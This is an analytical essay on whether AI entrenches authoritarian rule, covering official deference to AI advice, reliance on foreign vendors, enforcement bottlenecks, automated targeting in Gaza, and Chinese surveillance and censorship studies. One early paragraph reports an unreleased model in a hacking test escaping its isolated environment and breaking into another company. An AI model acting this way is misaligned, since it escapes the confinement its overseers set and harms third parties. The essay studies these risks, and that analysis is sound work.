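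Even then, the ruler would have to know that the machines were obeying him. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares his position with that of a Ming emperor, whose secretaries drafted decisions for him to approve in red ink. The emperor could always refuse, but he lost the practical ability to judge when he should. The paper finds the same pressure on officials who use AI. An official who wrongly overrides the machine takes all the blame, while one who follows it can blame the system, so the easiest course is to approve what it recommends.

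*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. A regime can promise an official a promotion or threaten him with prison, but neither works on a software agent, which may break the law or undermine the regime. The productivity gains that make AI attractive would also leave more citizens unemployed and angry.

A ruler can retrain a machine or switch it off rather than punish it, but he may not notice a problem in time. Schneier recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test inside an isolated environment, and the model got onto the open internet and broke into another company. Engineers at one of the world's most advanced AI companies had tried to confine it, and a dictator with less expert staff, or none, would be trusting such systems with his life.

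The possibility that an AI will disobey its ruler makes secure one-man rule look harder, but it helps citizens only by accident, because an AI that disobeys in pursuit of a badly specified goal is no more likely to spare a crowd than to fire on it.

### Renting the machines from abroad

Gunitsky and Schneier's article assumes that the praetorians come from the ruler's own country. Gunitsky has since pointed out that most autocracies cannot build leading AI and will have to rent it. Abu Dhabi's giant data centre, the flagship of the Emirati plans, is a joint project with OpenAI, which will operate it with the software company Oracle. The staff who matter most would then work for American firms under American law.

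Rulers who rely on a foreign company's AI model could suddenly lose access to it. Three days after Anthropic released its Fable model on 9 June 2026, the US government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from it. Schneier explains that Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut off access for everyone. The company restored access when the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The order was not aimed at an autocrat and lasted less than three weeks, but a ministry or secret police force that had handed its daily work to the model would have had to find another way to do it.

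*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes the general problem using principal-agent theory, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. The standard theory assumes the principal sets the terms and holds the bargaining power. Governments that buy AI often do neither, because the vendor, the standardised product and the infrastructure it runs on limit their choices.

A ruler may nevertheless prefer to depend on foreigners, because they have no relatives in rival factions. Byzantine emperors kept a bodyguard of northerners, the Varangians, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid a company run by the American Erik Prince half a billion dollars to raise a foreign battalion against internal revolt. Bahrain has staffed its police mostly with Pakistanis. Gunitsky concludes that renting foreign AI may make a palace coup less likely but exposes the ruler to pressure from the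 supplier's government. He adds that the Varangians stayed loyal because they had no stronger patron, whereas OpenAI has one.

Governments can also turn to Russian or Chinese suppliers. In June 2026 the deputy chairman of Sberbank, a Russian bank, told Reuters that it was offering Russian models that respect "local values" to countries in the Global South. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) argues that Russia is unlikely to supply many autocracies, because the lawmakers who write its AI rules understand the technology so poorly. China is a more serious supplier because it offers open-weight models. A government that runs such a model on its own computers need not fear that a foreign supplier will turn it off, but it still has to buy the chips, and it again depends on engineers at home to keep the model working.

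### From seeing to arresting

Lian (2026) raises a different objection in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*. He argues that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance but that "seeing is not enforcing". Regimes still rely on coercion by people who can shirk, defect or disobey, and he expects the costs of that reliance to rise in unexpected ways. His argument would apply even if AI surveillance worked perfectly, because a regime with a complete list of dissidents would still need people to arrest them.

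Two Russian cases show how many people it can take to punish a protester. In February 2026 a 15-year-old called Sonya wrote the surname of Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, on a bus stop in Stavropol Krai. Officers of the Centre for Combating Extremism were monitoring the district, and in June she received 70 hours of compulsory labour. A pensioner in Astrakhan called Yuri, whom the authorities identified from surveillance footage, got three years of restricted freedom for writing "No to War" on buildings. Getting from footage to a sentence normally takes an officer to identify the suspect, another to detain them, a prosecutor and a judge. Any of them could have obstructed the case, but nobody did, so we can infer little about whether people will refuse from the fact that they can.

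Officials do sometimes decline to use AI tools. In November 2020 the Los Angeles Police Department barred its officers from using outside face-recognition services such as Clearview. But that was a lawful decision in a democracy about which tool to use, and the commanders who made it risked little compared with an officer who refuses a direct order in Stavropol.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a bleaker case among the Russian elite. When the invasion of Ukraine began, senior officials still ran the state's finances and controlled appointments, but they had played no part in the decision to invade and could no longer even propose an alternative. Putin depended on them to run the country, but this gave them no veto. Anyone who argues that AI is dangerous because it frees rulers from depending on officials has to account for places where that dependence already did little to restrain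 them.

Lian's argument faces two other difficulties. One is that surveillance can reduce how much enforcement a regime needs. Global Voices observes that a state no longer has to display force constantly if citizens know it can identify them afterwards. Precise information also lets a ruler use fewer and more reliable enforcers. Suppose a protest of 50,000 people depends on forty organisers. A government that knows their names can send fifty hand-picked officers after them the night before. Otherwise, it has to send thousands of police against the crowd, including many who may sympathise with it.

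The other difficulty is that some punishments need no officer. In July 2026 Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney predicted surveillance systems that would notice litter or jaywalking and fine the offender immediately, like speed cameras for every rule. A government could also block a bank account or a train ticket automatically. But a person with nothing left to lose can ignore a fine, and then someone has to arrest him. Rulers therefore depend most on human enforcers when they face crowds and people who have stopped being afraid, which is when they are most likely to lose power.

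### How many people can refuse

The danger Amodei sees in having too few "fingers on the button" depends on how likely each person is to refuse, as well as on how many people there are. Suppose the ruler can't replace any of the people an order needs, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that everyone complies is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, with 20 people and 0.9³, or about 73%, with three. Automation that cut the number from 20 to three would therefore make the order about six times as likely to go through without making anyone more obedient.

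The calculation assumes that all 20 people are indispensable. If the ruler could manage with any 17 of them, the order would be carried out about 87% of the time, because usually three or fewer would refuse. By this reckoning, a ruler with spare people is better off than one with a tiny staff he cannot replace, which is why armies train reserves. The same reasoning explains why digital praetorians, as a small group that is hard to replace, would have so much leverage.

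A more doubtful assumption is that people decide separately. Soldiers talk, watch their officers and guess who will win, which fits Singh's account of coups. If they all copied one another perfectly, either everyone would comply or nobody would. The chance of compliance would then be 90% whether there were 20 people or three, so automation would gain the ruler nothing.

Real cases probably lie between these extremes. For example, each person might refuse with probability 2% on the 80% of occasions when the order looks routine, and with probability 42% on the other 20%, when the regime looks weak or the order is shocking. The average refusal rate is still 10%. All 20 people then comply about 53% of the time, and all three comply about 79% of the time, so cutting the number of people from 20 to three helps the ruler much less than it did when everyone decided alone.

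| How people decide | All 20 comply | All three comply |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 12% | 73% |
| Partly influenced by the same situation | 53% | 79% |
| Identically | 90% | 90% |

But the averages hide the difference between ordinary and shocking orders. When the order is shocking, as it is 20% of the time, the chance that all 20 comply is about one in 50,000, while the chance that all three do is about one in five. Automation therefore matters to a ruler mainly when he gives an order such as attacking a crowd.

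Machines' decisions can be correlated too. If a million drones run copies of one model, and its makers have trained it to refuse unlawful orders, the copies are likely to all refuse or all obey. Their number adds no protection, because a few engineers have in effect decided in advance how all of them will respond. The training could be a better safeguard than frightened conscripts if it holds, but it would be no safeguard if the person giving the orders also controls it. This is why Forethought emphasizes a rule that military AI must follow the law.

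### How far armed forces and police had automated by late 2026

None of this shows how many people an order to fire had to pass through in 2026. Armies keep their most advanced systems secret, and the public evidence is patchy and often second-hand.

American policy leaves considerable room for autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators of these weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It neither bans weapons that select and attack targets on their own nor requires a person to approve each shot. Drones do much of the killing in Ukraine, but Amodei acknowledged in January 2026 that they were not yet fully autonomous.

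The best-known case of automated targeting is Israel's war in Gaza. Woodhouse's *Authoritarianism as an Operating System* recounts 2024 reporting by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender used phone records, locations and social-media ties to score residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 as threats. Those above a threshold went onto a kill list, and the army could lower the threshold when it was short of targets. Another system, Where's Daddy, tracked the people on the list until they went home, where bombs often killed their families too.

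Woodhouse writes that the AI then sent the order to bomb, which overstates its part. +972's own reporting described soldiers approving the names, often in about 20 seconds each, and the Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. If +972 was right, people still chose the threshold and approved the strikes, but a person with 20 seconds to decide is like the emperor with the red ink, able to refuse but with no basis for doing so. A ruler can be free of such people's judgment without removing them.

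Global Voices' *AI warfare triggers Putin* (2026) reports that AI also played a large part in the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and that strikes had killed as many as 17 senior Iranian officials by 3 March. Using AI to find a minister quickly is different from letting it launch a missile without anyone's order, and the ability to kill foreign leaders is little help to a president who needs soldiers to occupy his own capital. If anything, strikes like these make rulers feel less secure. Global Voices noted that Moscow's mobile internet went down a week after the war started, though it allowed that this might be a coincidence.

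Police forces have automated less of the use of force than armies have. The Human Rights Foundation reports that a hackathon in the Indian state of Gujarat is to produce AI tools that would search the feeds of 80,000 police cameras, match faces against watch lists and alert officers. If the tools work, officers will get more alerts but will still have to make the arrests. Chinese prisons are testing cameras that monitor inmates' emotions, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, but guards had already put those inmates in custody.

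Publicly known systems in 2026 did much of the searching, but people still gave the orders and made the arrests. A ruler who wanted to attack a crowd in his own capital would still have needed many soldiers or police to cooperate, as rulers did a century ago. The number of people needed to choose whom to attack had fallen much further than the number needed to carry out an attack, and +972's account of Lavender suggests that some of those still choosing had too little time to act as a check.

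## Whether AI surveillance gives governments political control

As long as a ruler needs people to make arrests, AI surveillance helps him only if it lets them act sooner, choose better targets or frighten others out of protesting. Most of the systematic evidence on this comes from China, where local governments publish many of their purchasing contracts and researchers have collected records of protests, political arrests and censored posts.

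### Protests, purchases and the weather

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched incidents of unrest in China with government purchases from firms that make face-recognition AI. The researchers found 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 in a database of news reports. Only about a quarter were protests, and the rest were demands or threats, such as a threat to boycott something. The researchers also searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms. Police and other security agencies made 28,023 of these purchases. In one, from August 2018, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

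Security agencies bought more face recognition after unrest. When incidents of unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below the province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Purchases had hardly risen beforehand, which suggests that the agencies were reacting to the unrest. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year later, police departments that had bought the AI were hiring fewer officers, and more of their recruits had desk jobs.

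It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later unrest. Police buy face recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protests. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. Officials can't control it, but it affects whether people protest locally on days when there are protests elsewhere in the country. Beraja and colleagues identified the conditions that tended to go with unrest and found that those conditions produced less of it in prefectures that already had a lot of face recognition. One standard deviation more of the technology weakened the effect of the weather by about a quarter, so weather that would normally bring four extra incidents would bring three.

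Face recognition combined with many cameras cut the effect by about half, but cameras alone did not reduce unrest. The AI that banks, hospitals and schools bought made no clear difference either, which is evidence against the idea that prefectures with modern, well-run governments just have less unrest.

Unlike the weather, the amount of AI a prefecture owns is not effectively random. A police chief who buys face recognition may also recruit informers or press employers to settle wage disputes, and the researchers could test only some of these alternative explanations. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In their simplest model, the data are compatible with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The researchers say they do not think China's stability has rested mainly on AI so far.

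They also studied the companies. A firm that won its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Security contracts therefore helped to fund better AI, which in turn helped with repression. The single-risk view often lacks measured evidence that its parts strengthen one another, and this finding provides some. But these parts all belong to the surveillance strand, so the finding does not show that cameras make drones or automated tax offices more dangerous.

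### More arrests and slower growth in welfare

Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that a dictator who cannot tell committed opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied has to keep the whole population reasonably content, for example with pensions and hospitals. Once he can identify the committed opponents, it is cheaper to lock them up, because the others are unlikely to organise a protest without them.

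Xu tested this using the Golden Shield, a surveillance project that the Chinese police completed at different times in different places. The first phase, which some prefectures had finished by 2005, linked population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. The second phase added street cameras, which about 660 pilot counties had installed by 2012.

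Counties with the first phase spent 3.6% to 11.6% more on public security than they otherwise would have, depending on the statistical method, while their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly. The shortfall in social spending was about 60% larger than the extra money for security, so the police had not simply taken the money from other budgets. In the second phase, each county with the new cameras arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year. The average was 0.13, so arrests almost doubled. Across all the pilot counties, that is roughly 60 more recorded arrests a year. The records are incomplete, but they suggest that a government may need to punish few people if it knows whom to choose.

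By 2017 the difference in arrests had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, which would mean that surveillance had succeeded, or that people may have learned to hide from the cameras, which would mean that it had stopped working. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The comparison may also have become unreliable, because the pilot counties were supposed to demonstrate the cameras to the other counties, which may have bought their own by then.

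Xu measured what governments did, so the study does not directly show that they faced fewer protests as a result. Most of the tools it covers were databases, scanners and ordinary cameras, although the police later added face recognition. A government could therefore do much of this surveillance without AI.

### Xinjiang

Neither study covers Xinjiang well, although surveillance has been most oppressive there. Xu repeated the analysis of arrests without Xinjiang, Tibet and Beijing to check that these unusually repressive places did not explain the result. Beraja and colleagues left out contracts that provincial governments signed, which were almost 40% of the security agencies' AI contracts in Xinjiang.

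Evidence about Xinjiang comes mainly from survivors, satellite photographs and leaked documents. According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, a data platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. By the time the bulletin went out, officials had sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which the bulletin calls "education and training", and taken another 706 into criminal detention, together about two thirds of those flagged.

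AI's contribution to the resulting control is hard to isolate because the government built camps and checkpoints and recruited large numbers of police at the same time. The list would have been much less frightening without the camps, which the police could have filled without the platform, though perhaps with different people. The control was also uneven. In November 2022, after a fatal fire in a locked-down apartment block, crowds made up largely of Han Chinese marched in Urumqi, the regional capital. The densest surveillance in the country had not deterred them, probably because its main targets were Uyghurs.

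### What censored people teach a censor

AI systems learn to detect dissent from examples of it, but repression makes people hide their dissent, which leaves fewer examples to learn from. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, first called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". According to his abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI censors less accurately where there has been more censorship and repression, and the loss of accuracy is larger during crises, when people reveal what they really think.

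Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes how Yang reached this result. Yang scored the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, using a model that a Chinese social-media company used. The model was trained on what people were willing to say in public after decades of censorship, so it was poor at recognising what they might say if they stopped being afraid. Training it on more posts of the same kind barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, whose users did not face the same censorship, helped a great deal.

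Nathan Law, an exiled activist and former Hong Kong legislator, doubts that foreign data can solve the censors' problem. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), he points out that people on Weibo use puns and coded words that people on Twitter may not, and cites research in which foreign data did not make up for the political bias in the rest of the training data. Law's view is compatible with Farrell's account if foreign posts improve the model but still leave it worse than it would be in a country where people spoke freely.

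It is harder to show that worse censorship weakens a government. Farrell argues that rulers who suppress dissent lose track of public anger, and may then face a sudden collapse like East Germany's in 1989. One reader objected that the Chinese Communist Party has been in power since 1949 without good data on opinion, relying on local officials and informants. A badly informed government can also censor crudely. At a military parade in September 2025, microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law reports that discussion of this surged on Chinese platforms and then vanished. One WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about "immortality", but the message disappeared from his phone and the colleague never received it. Censors can block a word without software that understands jokes if they are willing to delete harmless messages too.

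### A million people and ten threats

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "calibration dilemma" for the autocrat's choice of how readily the software should flag people. They think better AI will not remove this dilemma, for three reasons. People change their behaviour once they know what the software looks for. Officials and vendors distort the data to please their superiors. Real opponents are also rare, so even accurate software will mostly flag harmless people.

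Their example is a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. Suppose this means that it catches 99% of the threats and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else. It finds 9.9 of the ten on average. But it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,990 people, which is about 10,000. Only about one flag in a thousand is right. In general, if p is the share of real threats in the population, s the share of them that the system catches, and c the share of harmless people it correctly ignores (its specificity), the share of flags that are right is

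ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless c is extremely close to 1. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of processing power can change this. That is true for a single check with a fixed error rate, but police can usually run more than one. If a second check, also 99% accurate and independent of the first, examined only the people the first one flagged, it would clear about 9,900 of the 10,000 harmless people and leave about 100.

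| Screening of one million people | Real threats found | Harmless people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 99% accurate | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two independent checks, each 99% accurate | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| One check with 99.99% specificity | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Three independent checks, each 99% accurate | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

A single check that correctly ignored 99.99% of harmless people would do about as well as two ordinary checks. Either way, about one suspect in eleven would be a real threat. That rate is far too low for a criminal court, but a secret police force could easily work with a list of 110 names.

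Independence between checks is hard to achieve, however. If the first check flagged a woman because someone else had been using her identity card, a second check that reads the same records will probably make the same mistake. If a tenth of the false flags had causes like this, which the second check could not detect, about 1,000 harmless people would stay on the list. The assumption that the system catches 99% of real opponents is even more doubtful. Software may catch 99% of the people it was trained on and far fewer of those who leave their phones at home and speak only in person. If there were ten threats in a million people and the first check caught half, it would miss five. Later checks would not find them, because they examine only the people the first check flagged.

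False alarms may also be a smaller burden than they seem. Scanning all 1.4 billion people in China once, at 99% accuracy, would produce about 14 million false flags. If an officer needed half an hour to check each one, the work would take seven million hours, or a year for about 3,500 officers, which a large state could manage. If the system produced a fresh set of false flags every day, the same work would need almost 1.3 million officers. But the software would probably keep flagging many of the same people, and the police could mark them as cleared. False alarms therefore limit constant, nationwide prediction much more than an occasional scan, for instance before a party congress.

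### What false alarms cost

Anastasopoulos and Lian rely most on the health codes that China used during the pandemic. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red status, which could stop them from travelling or even leaving home. Some people got red codes and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province who had lost access to their savings were planning to travel to protest when their codes turned red. Local officials had reportedly changed the codes deliberately. That November, people in many cities protested against the lockdowns, and in December the government abruptly lifted most of its restrictions.

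Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as proof that false positives build up anger until the government has to retreat. But in the Henan case, officials knew exactly whom they wanted to stop, so it was not a false positive in the ordinary sense. The case shows that officials can turn a medical tool against protesters, and that people who notice may stop believing the tool is neutral. The November protests were largely against the lockdowns, which confined everyone in a building whether or not the software had made a mistake. While the government relaxed the health rules, police tracked down and detained some of the protesters.

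How much false alarms matter therefore depends on who suffers them and whether those people can do anything about it. Pan described to Truex a tolerance of false positives, and Xinjiang shows how far it can go when most of the suspects belong to a minority that much of the country neither knows nor defends. Errors that fell on the urban middle class, or on officials and their families, would be harder to ignore. The dilemma still constrains a ruler who doesn't care about justice, because false alarms waste police time and turn people into enemies. But it constrains him much less than it would a government that can lose lawsuits and elections.

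The critics accept that AI works well when the police already have a suspect. In the example above, p was one in 100,000. If the police watch 1,000 known activists, of whom 100 are planning a protest, p is one in ten. A 99% accurate system will then correctly flag 99 people and wrongly flag nine, so more than nine flags in ten are right. The Golden Shield's list of petitioners worked on this principle. So did the Moscow Metro's cameras, which identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated on his own in 2019. The police already knew that the man in the picture had protested and needed only his name.

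Police can still identify the wrong person if the database is large. Suppose face-recognition software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. A search of the 30 million people in the Heilongjiang police's system would then produce about 30 wrong candidates for one photograph. If only one in a hundred of those people was in the city that day, and the police can exclude the rest, the expected number of wrong candidates falls to 0.3. Location records make it easy to exclude people this way, which is one reason separate databases become more dangerous when a government links them.

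### Fear of being watched

A government may not need its cameras to work very well if people believe they do. Anastasopoulos and Lian compare this to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates behave because they never know whether the guard is looking. They call the strategy a bluff and expect it to collapse when people see the system fail.

The 99% accurate system can discourage people from protesting even though almost everyone it flags to the police is harmless. Someone who opposes the government has a 99% chance of being flagged, compared with 1% for someone who keeps quiet, which is a strong reason to keep quiet. False alarms do little to weaken that reason until they become much more common. If the system flagged half of all harmless people, obedience would offer much less protection.

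Being flagged is a weaker threat if the police can't follow up most flags. If they have time to pursue only 100 of the 10,010 people on the list, and choose them at random, a real opponent has about a 1% chance of a visit. The threat then works only while people don't know how few visits there are. This supports the critics' advice to publicise the systems' failures, but publicity about successful arrests would strengthen the threat, and governments control most of the publicity.

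Fear can also wear off without any dramatic failure. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue from evidence in China that constant monitoring makes people follow everyday rules, partly because they check their own behaviour and watch one another. The effect weakens as people get used to the monitoring and revise their idea of the risk. Frightened people also hide their opinions from the software that is supposed to read them, which is the problem Yang describes, so the ruler's data will be a poor guide to whether a quiet country is loyal or only frightened for the time being.

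### When opponents are no longer rare

After women in Iran began openly defying the compulsory headscarf in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to detect them, but women kept going out bareheaded. In January 2026 millions of people demonstrated in all 31 provinces, in the largest protests since 1979. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the government survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have passed 30,000.

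Iran is evidence of a different limit to AI surveillance from the one in the million-person example. Cameras can easily detect a bare head, and offenders were common, but the government could not punish so many of them. Suppose that 100,000 people in a city of a million take part in an uprising, and the same 99% accurate system scans everyone. It correctly flags 99,000 of them and wrongly flags 9,000 others, so about 92% of the flags are right, but the police now have 99,000 participants to arrest. Surveillance is most useful to a ruler before a movement gets this large, when the organisers are few and he knows roughly where to look. After that he needs security forces who will shoot people or keep making arrests for months, and Iran's government had both.

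In China, no movement has come close to that size since 1989, but small protests are common. Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor has collected reports of them since 2022 from news media, civic groups and social media. It recorded 937 events in the third quarter of 2024, 27% more than a year earlier, and workers and homeowners led most of them. So surveillance has not made protest impossible, even in the country that has invested in it most heavily.

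Protest counts cannot show whether surveillance works, since it may be preventing other protests, as Carrozza and colleagues acknowledged. Suppose that unpaid wages and unfinished flats would have led to 100 protests in one year and 160 in the next, but surveillance prevented a tenth of them in the first year and a quarter in the second. The monitor would count 90 protests and then 120, a rise of a third, even though surveillance had become more effective. Changes in censorship, or in how well the monitor's staff find reports, could also raise or lower the counts.

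A raw count of protests also gives a strike over wages the same weight as a demand for Xi to resign. Some scholars whom Beraja and colleagues cite argue that Beijing learns from news of local unrest what provincial officials would prefer to hide, which would explain why the censors leave much of that news alone. A government that uses AI to identify political organisers but tolerates wage disputes could have a great deal of control even as protests increase.

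### Software that reads whole conversations

Most of this evidence concerns software that recognises faces or scores single posts. Language models can read a person's messages over several months and judge each remark in context. *The party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian think tank ASPI, describes China using such models to automate censorship and stop dissent before it spreads. Law writes that AI does the first scan of most material on the big Chinese platforms and that people still decide the ambiguous cases. He also cites leaked documents about surveillance systems that China sells abroad, in which AI flags users as suspicious and human analysts review the alerts and adjust the system's sensitivity.

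Language models can reduce the labor needed for a second check, although the formula for false alarms stays the same. In the example of 14 million false flags across China, the follow-up would have kept 3,500 officers busy for a year. If a model first read the full history of everyone on the list, with 99% accuracy and errors independent of the first system's, about 140,000 harmless people would remain, and 35 officers could look into them in a year. Even if a new list of that size arrived every day, the work would take fewer than 13,000 officers. This is probably the most important way recent AI weakens the critics' argument, since they assume that human checks create a bottleneck that cancels out the speed of the machines.

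This gain depends on the models making independent errors. A second model trained on the same posts, or a copy of the first with different instructions, may share the first model's blind spots. Political labels are also a problem because officials decide what counts as a threat and may change their definition next month, whereas a model learning to tell faces apart has a correct answer to learn from.

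Language models also ease Yang's dilemma. He found that Chinese-language posts from outside the country made the censor more accurate, and large models train on enormous amounts of such writing, including Taiwanese newspapers and the social media posts of Chinese people abroad. In *Authoritarianism could poison AI*, however, Yang writes that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the problem. His experiment used an older kind of model, so it cannot show how much the problem would still affect today's models, and Law gives no error rates for the systems now in use.

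Some limits on AI surveillance don't depend on how well the software understands text. In November 2022 protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for. People later learned to recognise the gesture and so, presumably, did the software, but by then the protests had reached several cities. As Law puts it, "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read." A model that can follow a joke will probably catch the second use of a new symbol faster than older systems did, which would give protesters hours instead of days before it is censored. The model still can't read a conversation between two people who go for a walk and leave their phones at home, though if few others do that, the missing phone signal may itself be enough to put them on a watchlist.

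## Whether surveillance, military and administrative systems join up in practice

A police watch list becomes more useful when officers can add records from other offices, such as a suspect's address, car or benefit claims, and more dangerous when an army can choose targets from it. On the single-risk view, such connections should be common, while on the contingent-links view they should appear only where a particular office, contract or law creates them. Researchers can check part of this, because contracts, technical documents and court records contain evidence of connected systems.

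### Six systems in six countries

Sania and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They followed six AI systems through ten stages: the original idea, public justification, purchasing, design, connection to other systems, testing, launch, oversight, built-in safeguards and current state. At each stage they looked for features that promoted any of their six marks of authoritarian practice. They expected the features to differ significantly between liberal democracies, hybrid regimes and autocracies.

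In the United States, police departments, businesses and homeowners' associations in more than 6,000 cities use number-plate cameras made by Flock Safety. The camera network connects to national databases such as the FBI's. In Britain, 13 police forces use live face recognition from vans to look for suspects. Amsterdam tried to predict which welfare applications were fraudulent with a system called SlimmeCheck. The Israeli military used Lavender to score people in Gaza as possible militants. Sfera is the face-recognition payment system on the Moscow Metro. Police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to find suspects. It gathers biometric, medical, utility, location and communications data, and officials can also record that a resident has donated to a mosque.

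The table shows how Sania and colleagues coded the systems on the two points that bear most directly on links between the strands.

| System | Country | Police or army takes over civilian administrative data | Connected to lethal military systems | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock cameras | United States | No | No | Expanding |
| Face-recognition vans | United Kingdom | Yes | No | Expanding |
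| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | No | No | Dropped |
| Lavender | Israel | No | Yes | Reportedly out of use, unconfirmed |
| IJOP | China | Yes | No | Expanding |
| Sfera | Russia | Yes | No | Expanding |

In the six cases, police took over civilian records in three countries, and an army connected software to weapons in a fourth. No system has both kinds of link. The paper's conclusion mentions "co-optation and integration of administrative and military infrastructures" as a recurring feature, which readers could easily misread to mean that some government had merged the two.

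The table's entries for Lavender and the British vans need qualifying. Lavender drew on phone records and social-media ties, so information about civilians did help to select people for bombing, though it presumably came from military intelligence rather than a tax or welfare office. The British "yes" is the weakest, because the paper names no civilian databases for the vans. It names several for Sfera, including public services, local administration and passports, and gives second-hand car records as an example for IJOP.

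Sania and colleagues found that their expectation about regimes was mostly wrong. They found that the United States, Britain, China and Russia all integrated data widely, and that systems in both Xinjiang and Gaza used arbitrary signs of guilt. In Xinjiang, a facial expression could count against someone. In Gaza, Lavender treated frequent changes of phone or address as suspicious, although people in a war often have to change both. Sania and colleagues conclude that design and deployment choices matter as well as the type of regime, and that the systems did not need to be very capable. IJOP, for example, collected data with advanced computer vision but used simple rules to select people for detention.

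The findings vary by regime more than this summary suggests. Bernard noticed that information control and anticipatory repression (acting against people in advance) appeared in the Chinese and Russian systems, while safeguards that exist only for show were more of a concern in the American and Israeli ones. If one of the six marks appears in exactly two of the six systems, the probability that those two are the autocracies by chance is one in 15, and this happened with two marks. But the coding may explain the pattern. Sania and colleagues define information control to include invasive surveillance, and that definition seems to cover a number-plate network in 6,000 cities.

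The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of the regime from the effect of the system. The Dutch case is about welfare and the Israeli one about war, so a difference between them could come from the software's purpose. Freedom House rates four of the countries "free" and two "not free", so the study has no "partly free" countries, the category that includes most hybrid regimes. It covers only systems with enough public documentation in English, so a secret system linking an army's targeting to a tax office's files would probably not have qualified. Most of its sources date from before September 2025. The analysis is limited to features that enable authoritarian practices and leaves features that restrain them for later work, so it cannot show how often governments keep their systems apart.

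These cases provide some evidence about causes. IJOP, Lavender and the Flock network each followed a security crisis. Moscow presented Sfera as a modern way to pay fares, and Amsterdam wanted to catch welfare fraud. The single-risk view relies on a different cause, a ruler replacing people who might refuse orders.

### Records that move between offices

Sfera, the Moscow metro's facial recognition system, shows how systems can become linked after launch. Passengers gave the metro images of their faces to pay fares, and in 2022 police detained 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests after the system identified them. A Russian law passed that year restricts how biometric data is handled but exempts intelligence, national security and law enforcement agencies, the users most likely to abuse it.

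In the United States, surveillance records pass between private camera owners, police and federal agencies without central direction. Flock's private customers own the data their cameras collect, and they receive no legal or ethical training. According to Sania and colleagues, informal arrangements between these owners and police officers let federal agencies get round state laws on number-plate data. They cite two news sites. In June 2025, CalMatters reported that California police were illegally sharing such data with immigration and border agencies, and 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. Officers have to log a reason for each search, but many give reasons too vague for an auditor to use.

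This network formed without anyone having to plan a national tracking system. A homeowners' association wanted to stop car thefts, a local officer did a favour for a federal one, and Flock could not detect the abuse. The contingent-links view explains well how such a network begins. But people immigration officers traced through it would have faced surveillance and federal police power together, and a state law against sharing the data had apparently not protected them.

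These links may also be hard to undo. Carrozza and colleagues point out that once a government has connected a face-recognition network to national identity databases, removing the network is politically and technically difficult, even if the government that bought it is no longer in power. A cautious ministry could therefore build the connection for ordinary policing, and a successor could use it to identify opponents.

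European governments have also sought wider access to records. Barez and colleagues describe 42 recommendations from an official European Union working group, which a German news site published in 2024. The recommendations include wider retention of telecommunications data and more cooperation across borders. The EU's AI Act also has a national-security exemption, whose limits are open to dispute. These examples show that officials want access and have legal room to seek it, but not that any European government has merged its welfare, police and military files.

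### One supplier, several customers

The data company Palantir is the clearest example of a single supplier of surveillance, military and administrative systems. Barez and colleagues report that its public-sector contracts in Europe grew from tens of millions of euros in 2016 to hundreds of millions in 2024, and that its customers included Britain's National Health Service, the EU's border agency Frontex and national defence ministries.

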